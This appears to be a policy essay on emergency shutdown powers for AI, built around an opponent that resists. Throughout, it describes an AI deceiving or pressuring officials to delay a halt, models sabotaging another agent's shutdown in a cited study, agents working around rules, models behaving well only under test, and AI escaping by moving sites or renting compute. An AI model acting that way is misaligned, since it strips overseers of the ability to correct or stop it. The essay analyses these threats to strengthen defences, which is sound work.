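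Some future data centres may hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites 59 planned sites that would have their own power supply, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Not all of them will be built, since local opposition and doubts about reliability are already slowing some projects.

### Triton

In 2017 a safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia went into emergency mode and shut itself down. Newsbiella's *Triton* (2026) recounts that technicians took the shutdown for an ordinary fault and restarted the system. Investigators later found malicious software, now known as Triton, written for the plant's safety controllers.

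These controllers detect dangerous pressures, temperatures and gas leaks and stop the process before it explodes. Engineers keep them separate from the plant's other computers so that they still work when everything else fails. The attackers still reached them and secretly tried to disable their protective functions, but an error in the attackers' code triggered a safe shutdown.

The US government and the security firm Mandiant traced Triton to a Russian state research institute, but Russia denied involvement. Newsbiella assumes that the attackers planned to cause an explosion next. Nobody observed them attempt this, though there are few other reasons to secretly disable a safety system.

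The investigators reported that the controllers shut down when a comparison between their redundant processors failed. Engineers duplicate processors because a chance fault rarely hits two of them in the same way. Here the comparison caught an attacker's mistake, but correct malicious code, identical on every processor, would presumably have passed it. The plant was protected because the controllers were designed to stop the process when a check fails. The shutdown also warned the technicians, who at first took it for a chance fault because those are much more common than attacks.

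### Not knowing who is attacking

Detectors can work perfectly and still leave officials unsure whom they are fighting. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Infinite Potential* with a RAND exercise, "Robot Insurgency", which they ran four times starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the senior members of the National Security Council advising the President. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

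In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second half, set a week later, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through systems worldwide. The agents' motive is unknown.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks, which they could not do while preparing for war with it.

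Suppose that the response that fits the true attacker limits the loss to 20, a response aimed at the wrong one leaves it at 100, and measures that make sense whoever is responsible hold it to 50. If officials give their main suspect a probability of *p*, acting against that suspect brings an expected loss of

20*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 80*p*

This is below 50 only when *p* is above 62.5 per cent. An attacker can therefore limit officials to general measures by keeping every suspect below that level, without having to frame anyone convincingly.

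Those general measures can still include a halt. Participants named hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Under Lieu's bill, however, the Secretary would first have to conclude that an AI system was responsible. A power to isolate a suspect data centre without first identifying the attacker would remove one reason to wait.

The exercise has limits as evidence. Smith and colleagues chose a loss-of-control story in advance, and the script supplied the answer after a week, whereas a real investigation may never find one. The participants also discussed what they would need, not whether it would work.

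Even an ordinary failure can leave doubt about its cause. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* reports that after a nationwide ground stop of American flights in November 2026, officials ruled out a cyberattack and blamed outdated equipment and the replacement of copper wiring with fibre-optic cable. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that a senator called for an independent investigation and that all 13 Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee demanded to know the root cause.

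### Pressure on the people who decide

An AI could also pressure the officials. In Brown's example the agent has access to hospitals and utilities, so an official considering a shutdown has to wonder what the agent would do to those services before it was shut down. This resembles a hostage-taking, except that the official may not know how many people are at risk.

Deception may need even less, because an AI that wanted to delay a halt would only have to convince officials that they needed another day of analysis, not that it was harmless. The RAND participants wanted to know which systems were most vulnerable, what a shutdown would do to the economy and how the public would react. These are sensible questions that take time to answer. Officials may not need much encouragement to wait. OpenAI's staff let the June run continue although nobody is known to have deceived them.

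No AI system is known to have coerced an official into leaving it running. The concern is what a more capable system could do with access that agents have already shown they can get.

### Safeguards out of reach

In the four-safeguard example, adding a fifth safeguard that the opponent can also reach lowers the probability of total failure from 24 to 17 per cent. Adding one that the opponent cannot reach, and that fails only by chance, 1 time in 10, lowers it to 2.4 per cent. With only reachable safeguards, it would take 26 in total to get back to 1 in 10,000.

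A sensor is most useful when its readings do not pass through the system it measures. An AI that writes its own logs can falsify them, but a meter on the building's power line or a counter for data leaving the site can run on equipment where the AI has no account. These sensors can show that a supposedly idle machine is busy, but not what it is doing.

Officials also need a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the affected network. Participants in one run of the RAND exercise pointed out that a rogue AI spreading worldwide would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet infrastructure, so orders to companies and allies might not arrive or might be forged. They wanted a separate, trusted channel. It would have to be set up before the emergency, and the people at both ends would need practice using it.

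Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and other machines, since a compromised machine might ignore an order sent over a network. Participants in two of the runs worried about the switches' security and about civil rights. People also have to use physical controls properly. The safety controllers at the Saudi plant had a physical key meant to block changes to their programs, but staff had left it in the position that allows changes.

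A shutdown switch also has to control the hardware the AI is running on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as fairly straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres and somebody has identified the hardware it uses. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, says in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that an AI that rented computers from another provider would leave "no one to turn you off". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. The impossible cases call for investment beforehand to limit what an AI could attack, because no switch would help afterwards.

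If one official can be deceived or pressured, several people should be able to act, but the rule for combining their decisions matters. Suppose the opponent has a 0.3 probability of stopping each official from acting, and each official mistakenly orders a halt after 2 per cent of false alarms.

| Who can order the halt | Opponent prevents it | Needless halt after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 30% | 2% |
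| Three officials, who must all agree | 66% | less than 0.001% |
| Any two of three | 22% | 0.1% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 6% |

Requiring all the officials to agree, the usual protection against rash decisions, is the worst rule against an opponent who wants to prevent action. Letting any two of three officials decide protects better than a single official against both rash decisions and blocked ones. These figures assume that the opponent has to deal with each official separately. If all three read the same falsified report, they fail together and the rule hardly matters, so each needs their own source of information.

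Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI monitoring the written reasoning of others. Taking people out of these decisions makes shutdown faster and leaves no official to persuade. But shutdown then depends on the monitor, which may adopt the point of view of the agents it reads, as the July investigators' model tended to.

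### Disconnecting when contact is lost

The strongest defense against an opponent who blocks orders is to make halting the default. Trains have long had a handle or pedal that the driver must keep pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. An AI system could similarly run only while it keeps receiving fresh permission from outside, so that cutting the line would halt the system instead of blocking an order to halt.

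The signal still has to mean what operators think it means. In January 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. His weight apparently held down the deadman pedal, which brakes the train when released, and the train derailed, killing him and six others. An AI that could produce its own permissions could deliberately keep a similar safeguard from triggering, so the equipment that issues and checks permissions has to be outside its reach.

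If an AI service disconnects by default when it loses contact, an opponent can also force a halt by cutting the link. Suppose the link fails by chance 50 times a year, for 10 minutes on average, with long outages much rarer than short ones. If the service disconnects after 10 minutes without contact, chance outages cause about 18 needless halts a year. If it waits an hour, they cause about one every eight years. Waiting longer almost eliminates accidental halts, but an opponent who can keep the link down for 61 minutes can still cause a halt at any time, and an AI that has really escaped gets an extra 50 minutes before the service disconnects.

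Two independent links would make the provocation harder, because an opponent would have to cut both. The default could also start with a narrower step that blocks the system's outside access but keeps its stored work.

The default could harm people who have nothing to do with AI if it applied to many sites at once. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) explains that when a data centre suddenly disconnects from the grid, the loss of demand may raise the grid's frequency and the local voltage, and that reconnecting quickly can lower both. After one mass disconnection, a senior manager at PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, told the WSJ that he worried about the same thing happening with 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. Operators could shut sites down a few at a time, but the remaining sites would keep running in the meantime.

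## Which features of existing regimes hold against an intelligent opponent

An official designing an emergency power for AI can copy individual features of existing regimes, but some survive an intelligent opponent much better than others. Three tests help to sort them: whether a feature still works once the opponent has read about it (the reading test), when the opponent can time its actions around it (the timing test), and when the opponent can trigger it deliberately (the provocation test).

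A shop's fire alarm would pass all three if fire were the only danger, but a burglar can exploit it. He can learn from the evacuation plan which door the staff will leave open. If the bell rings for a test every Monday at ten, he can force a window then, when nobody pays attention to the noise. Or he can set off the alarm himself and wait for the shop to empty.

A feature "holds" if officials could copy it roughly as it is, "holds if changed" if it could be made to work without defeating its purpose, and "fails" otherwise. These verdicts are judgements based on a handful of cases, and some are close.

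### Who may act, and on what signal

Authority granted in advance to a named holder works well against an intelligent opponent. One that reads the statute learns whom to deceive or threaten, but the holder still has the power to act. Lawyers don't have to look for a legal basis, so the opponent gains no time from that delay. If the opponent fakes an emergency, the holder can examine the claim and refuse to act.

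This part is also the one most often missing. Oren Perez analysed 1,213 AI incidents for *The Law of Stop* and found that roughly 80 per cent had no usable stop. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, the missing element was legal rather than technical in four out of five of those cases. That works out to about 64 per cent of all the incidents. The sample covers AI incidents in general, so it may be weak evidence about escapes from control, but it suggests that a statute would often do more good than more engineering.

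It is harder to decide who should hold the power. *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, describes a dilemma. If the state holds the switch, the government gains a very serious power over private companies. If the developers hold it, the last safeguard rests with firms racing each other to build more powerful models. But a law can give the switch to both, so that an opponent has to stop both from acting, and either can act when the other is reluctant.

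A published numerical threshold fails as a limit on an intelligent opponent. The opponent can stay just under it, rush to act before it takes effect, as sellers do near a market halt, or deliberately push the measured quantity over it. A threshold is still useful for requiring officials to act, since they may hesitate even after ten deaths. It can also determine which systems a law covers, because a model cannot reduce the computing power already used to train it, although its developer could plan around the threshold. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates thresholds for computing power as ready to use and thresholds for a model's capabilities as still needing significant work.

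Automatic action does best on the timing test because it leaves no gap between trigger and halt. It does worst on provocation because nobody can refuse to act when an opponent sets off the trigger. The automatic halts that people already tolerate, such as an airliner's short climb or a 15-minute trading pause, mostly do little harm. Halting a widely used AI model would do much more. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns of economic harm if a switch is "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Automatic action therefore holds only if it is limited to steps that an opponent would gain little by provoking.

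### How far the halt goes

Graduated steps limit the harm an opponent can do by provoking a response, because the first step causes little disruption. But each step also lets the opponent anticipate the next, so the first should already cut the opponent's reach. Throttling a system, which Lieu's bill would allow, slows it down but leaves all its connections in place.

According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that stopping an agent's own process may not be enough, and that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the machines running their models. If an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent does not cancel the payment, and the operator's dashboard shows no activity while other systems carry out the agent's earlier instructions.

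A blanket halt, like the grounding of US civil aircraft in September 2001, works even against an opponent that has read the rules, because there is no exempt category to hide in. The opponent can still act before the halt, and provoking a blanket halt does more damage than provoking any other kind. Blanket halts therefore suit a late stage, after a person has weighed the evidence.

A halt may also look more complete than it is. *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, a newspaper article from September 2026, quotes the law professor Thinh Nguyen on how agents work. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding program that gives the model its memory and tools. If the model is cut off, the harness can connect to another company's model, or to a Chinese one. Nguyen says a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code. So shutting down one company's product is a narrow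 halt that would barely disrupt an agent built to switch models.

### What officials measure and what they practise

Independent measurement holds up because knowing about a power-line meter does not help an AI that cannot reach it, and a meter that runs continuously leaves no gap to exploit. An AI could set the meter off by running useless calculations, but that would itself be misbehaviour worth investigating. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates monitoring at the data-centre level as ready for use. It puts both monitoring software and special features built into chips in its lowest category, and notes that software may be easier to subvert.

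An AI assigned to monitor another looks like a poor independent check, because it might protect the agent it watches. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a September 2026 study by Amelie Knecht and three colleagues, gave 17 models the chance to interfere with another agent's shutdown. Financial Express reports that interference occurred in 38.3 per cent of the test runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. The set-ups were artificial, and models may treat them differently from real ones.

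Drills remain useful against an intelligent opponent if planners agree on a way to mark a real emergency. On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers in Boston telephoned the military about a hijacking and were first asked whether it was real or an exercise. The Air Force had an exercise planned that day. An opponent who knew the date of a drill could count on a similar pause.

Many drills also rehearse a hazard that does not react. The ash forecasters' simulated volcano follows its script whatever the airlines do. A drill for AI needs someone playing the opponent who is free to change plans when the defenders act. Practising on the AI itself is less reliable, because a model that recognises a rehearsal may behave well only while it is being tested. Newsom's order calls for independent and continuing checks that emergency shutdown mechanisms work. These checks can show that the equipment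 cuts the connection, but not whether a model would interfere with it in a real emergency.

### Rules that everyone can read and rules that everyone shares

Publicity fails the reading test because an adversary can read whatever is published, but the public cannot hold officials to rules it has never seen. Publicity still works against an adversary if officials publish some information and withhold the rest.

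Uniform rules across countries are harder to assess, because their value depends on whether the opponent needs to get past one country's defences or all of them. Suppose five countries each use a detector that an escaped AI can get past with probability 0.3. If the detectors are identical, a trick that works in one country works in all five. If they differ enough that the AI's chances in each country are independent, it is more likely to get past at least one detector but less likely to get past all five.

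| What the AI needs | The same detector in all five countries | Five different detectors |
|---|---|---|
| One country where it can run unnoticed | 30% | 83% |
| All five countries at once | 30% | 0.2% |

Variety among countries helps an AI that only needs somewhere to run, because it can look for the weakest country, while uniformity helps one that needs to act everywhere at once. If all five countries used the same two independent detectors, both figures would fall to 9 per cent. A common rule requiring more than one kind of measurement is therefore better than either extreme.

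Shared rules are also slow to change. The WHO's "pandemic emergency" alert category took effect more than 15 months after members adopted it. An AI that found a loophole in a treaty could exploit it for at least that long. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends drafting agreements before a crisis and building them from parts that governments can replace. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, which countries agreed on relatively quickly because an American-led draft had been ready for years.

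| Feature | If the opponent has read it | If he can time his moves | If he can set it off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named authority, granted in advance | Learns whom to target | No delay to find a legal basis | The holder can refuse | Holds, and better with several holders |
| Public numeric trigger | Stays just below it | Acts just before it | Pushes the number over | Fails as a limit on him; still binds officials |
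| Automatic action | Knows exactly what will happen | No gap to use | Gets the halt every time | Holds if changed: only for cheap, narrow steps |
| Graduated steps | Knows what comes next | Acts between steps | Gains little from the first | Holds if changed: cut his reach first |
| Blanket halt | No exempt category to hide in | Can act only beforehand | Does the most damage | Holds if changed: late, and only after a human decision |
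| Independent measurement | Cannot reach the meter | No gap if it runs continuously | Reveals himself, if he is the one on the meter | Holds |
| Drills | Learns the routine | Strikes during one | Little to gain | Holds if changed: somebody plays the opponent |
| Publicity and accountability | Knows whatever officials publish | Plans around it | Knows what evidence to fake | Holds if changed: publish the method, withhold the settings |
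| Uniform rules across countries | One trick works everywhere | Uses the hole until states amend the rule | One fake can halt systems everywhere | Holds if changed: a common minimum with several detectors |

### Two kinds of incident, two kinds of response

The table treats the opponent as given, whereas Gruetzemacher first divides incidents by whether there is one. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against human control. In an accidental one, people lose control because of how systems interact. For example, trading programs might react to each other faster than people can intervene, or many agents might compete for electricity until the supply runs short.

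For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those in stock markets and nuclear reactors. They work because these accidents consist of systems reacting to one another, and breaking the connection stops the reaction. Against an adversary, he recommends escalation, in which officials deliberately impose increasingly severe measures, with approval from progressively higher authorities. Circuit breakers reset quickly, but an escalated measure stays in force until someone verifies that the system is contained.

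He combines this division with three classes of severity.

| Class | What it involves | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human approval at set points | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using another AI against it |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting networks, denying computing power, international action |
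| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries | Shutting down power and production, at catastrophic cost |

The harm that justifies a class of measures should be roughly as large as the harm the measures would do. Class 2 measures would do enormous harm, since losing power, food deliveries and medical supplies could affect billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore advises governments to prepare for the effects of their measures, and suggests food supply as the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied it. Leaders who know a shutdown is survivable are more likely to order one, and an AI weighing a takeover would have more reason to believe they will.

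The division is consistent with most of the verdicts above. Circuit breakers fail against an adversary mainly because the adversary can read or provoke them, and an accident does neither. The division is less convincing for one kind of accident on Gruetzemacher's list, in which people grow more dependent on AI over years until they cannot do without it. There is no sudden movement for a circuit breaker to detect, and by then a halt would remove systems that everybody needs.

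Gruetzemacher borrows his escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, where each step signals resolve and leaves the other side a way to back down. He says his version is more about proportion and who must approve each step. That change makes sense, because an AI that expects to be deleted at the end of the ladder has no reason to back down halfway.

Circuit breakers are generally a poor fit for Class 2, because a false alarm would do so much damage, but he allows an exception. If an emergency might destroy people's ability to carry out containment at all, an automatic shutdown with an extreme threshold could be useful against either kind of incident. He also suggests that the most severe measures might start by default if nobody can reach the people in charge of the infrastructure. An opponent could then trigger the most severe shutdown just by cutting communications for long enough. The default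 disconnection of a single AI service has the same flaw, but a needless halt there interrupts service for only a few hours. A default shutdown of a power grid would be reckless unless the threshold required several independent signs that an opponent could not fake all at once.

### When nobody knows which kind it is

The main trouble with the framework is that officials may not know, when they decide, whether they face an accident or an adversary. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his scope and concedes that he has not worked out what telling the two apart would involve in practice. It could be hard, since in one of his own accidental scenarios deeply embedded systems start to coordinate in ways that "resemble adversarial action" but arise from complexity alone.

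In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, the players' responses likewise depended on whom they blamed. An adversary can exploit this by making an attack look like an accident, which gets a milder response. Technicians at the Saudi plant mistook the Triton attack for an accident.

The July break-in fits neither category well. By Gruetzemacher's definition it involved no adversary, but the agents adapted to a rule, and such adaptation is his reason for wanting escalation. Officials can at least watch whether a system changes its behaviour to get around their response.

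A mixed scheme uses this. An automatic narrow step comes first, whatever the cause, and people then decide whether to go wider. Suppose, with invented figures, that a circuit breaker limits the loss from an accident to 5 but leaves it at 100 against an adversary. Full escalation costs 30 if the cause was an accident and holds the loss to 40 if it was not. The mixed scheme is slightly clumsier than a pure circuit breaker, with a loss of 8 in an accident, and slower than immediate escalation, with a loss of 50 against an adversary. If *p* is the probability of an adversary, the expected losses are

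circuit breaker: 5 + 95*p*

escalation: 30 + 10*p*

mixed scheme: 8 + 42*p*

| Probability of an adversary | Circuit breaker | Escalation | Mixed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5 | 31 | 12.2 |
| 30% | 33.5 | 33 | 20.6 |
| 80% | 81 | 38 | 41.6 |

The mixed scheme is best when *p* is between about 6 and 69 per cent, so officials would not need a precise estimate. But this holds only if the narrow step does not help the adversary much. If that step gives a warning that raises the adversary's damage under the mixed scheme from 50 to 80, the range shrinks to between 13 and 35 per cent. Whether a mixed scheme answers the objection therefore depends on what the narrow step takes away. Throttling a system warns it but leaves all its connections in place, while cutting off its network access warns it and removes them.

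The first step also produces evidence. Suppose officials put the chance of an adversary at 30 per cent, and that trouble reappears by another route in 6 out of 10 adversarial cases but only 1 in 10 accidents. If it reappears, the probability of an adversary rises to

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 72 per cent

If it does not, the probability falls to 16 per cent. OpenAI had such evidence available in July, when agents replaced their lost message board within three days. If anyone had been looking, a rule requiring a wider halt after any workaround would have triggered one then.

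A patient adversary could defeat this by going quiet. If trouble reappears no more often with an adversary than with an accident, the estimate stays at 30 per cent however long officials watch. A quiet period is therefore only weak evidence of an accident, though a workaround is good evidence of an adversary.

### Matching the halt to the incident

Even officials who know what they face have to choose among many ways to halt an AI. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts these by level, from chips and buildings up to software and networks. Each level has its own owners, who may have no connection to the AI's developer, and action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect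 a single chip or everything.

The right response depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block his address or account. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once and much more coordination. Before giving an order, officials should be able to say where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

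Officials can prepare two of the answers in advance by keeping a list of who controls what, with telephone numbers, and agreeing on how to confirm a halt. Lieu's bill covers little of that list because its orders go to the company that developed the AI, while a cloud provider or network operator may control the measures.

An adversary has most reason to hide the origin of the incident. Suppose an agent is running at one of ten sites. If it cannot move, officials who close the sites one at a time will find it after 5.5 closures on average. If it can move and knows the order of closures, it can stay ahead of them until the tenth. If officials choose each site at random, the average returns to 5.5 even though the agent can move, because it cannot know which site to avoid. If it can copy itself, the order doesn't matter, and officials have to close all ten sites at nearly the same moment.

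The advice to choose the least disruptive measure that will stop the incident is therefore sound when officials know roughly where the AI is. If they don't, even the least disruptive measure that works may be very disruptive, and better monitoring beforehand is the easiest way to avoid that.

### Halts with global reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three ways to respond if an AI had already spread around the world and threatened human survival. Vermeer looked for measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

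The most violent is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. Only about 100,000 square kilometres under each explosion would receive more than three quarters of the pulse's maximum strength. Reaching a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 warheads

The nuclear explosions could not all be set off together, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and the ordinary construction of large computing facilities may shield them well. Power lines are more exposed, so the pulse might harm people's ability to fight the AI more than it harmed the AI. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

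Shutting down the internet would be slower than it sounds. One way is to disable the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, run its 13 root servers. But local copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day. Vermeer calls the directory "a solution to a human problem", and an AI could bypass it by using the numerical addresses directly.

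Another way to disrupt the internet is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes they announce to each other, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. Cutting the physical connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 existing and planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though an AI could still send smaller amounts by other routes. These measures would hamper the AI but not remove it, and people would have to hunt it down without the internet.

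The remaining option is to release other software against the escaped AI, and the provocation test applies to this software too. Vermeer describes programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would search for it and delete it. He considers these relatively more promising but highly speculative. The hunter might need as much freedom as the escaped AI to win, which would make it hard to control. It would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the escaped AI would have to steal what it used. Ideally the programs would contain a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the escaped AI might find it and use it against them.

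Vermeer's assumptions are deliberately demanding, since having to act alone and at once rules out most of the helpful measures. He told the newspaper that stopping an AI in a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy". He concludes that governments should agree beforehand on joint local, regional and national measures. That fits the narrow first step, which has to be taken while the AI is still in a specific place.

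### Secrecy and accountability

Random levels, hidden meters and an unpredictable order of closures all work better if the opponent does not know the details. But a government that can shut down a company's main product for undisclosed reasons could also use that power against a company it dislikes, and outsiders could not tell.

The American no-fly list shows how this can go wrong. The government kept its criteria from terrorists by refusing to tell people whether they were on the list or why, but this also left innocent people with no way to answer an accusation. Thirteen people sued, and in 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the procedure for challenging a listing violated their right to due process. The government then began to tell citizens and permanent residents whether they were listed, and sometimes gave reasons.

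Chatham House recommends that emergency powers start automatically under predefined conditions, within limits set by the courts and with strict transparency. Such conditions, once published, would fail the reading test if they were the only trigger. But the powers it proposes are modest, such as demanding data quickly, temporarily restricting operations and opening international channels. An opponent who triggered them would gain little, and officials could still decide whether to use stronger powers.

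The two aims conflict less if officials separate the method from its current settings. The law can state who may act, what they may do, for how long and how to appeal. The latest random level, the position of the meters and the order of closures can stay secret until afterwards. To prevent officials from inventing the settings after the event, the law could make them write the settings down beforehand, add a long random number and publish a hash of the document, which is a short code computed by a standard formula. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, and changing a single digit of the document would produce a different hash. Afterwards officials release the document, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. Without the random number, an opponent who knew that the level was a whole number from 0 to 100 could compute all 101 hashes and see which one matched.

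A matching fingerprint proves that officials did not alter the settings later, but not that the settings were fair. Officials might have written down a very low level for one company from the start. A judge or inspector who holds a sealed copy could check for this in advance, but an opponent could try to deceive each additional person who knows the settings.

The larger the halt, the less secrecy officials should be allowed. A company that loses its network connection for an hour can reasonably wait for an explanation. If officials keep its product offline for weeks, a court should see their evidence within days, even if the opponent learns something from the hearing. By then the opponent knows officials have found it, so secrecy protects less than it did before the halt.

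The secret part also has to stay secret from AI systems. If officials draft the settings with an AI assistant, or store them on a network where AI agents work, they should assume that a capable model could read them. The settings are a short list of numbers, so officials can easily keep them on paper.
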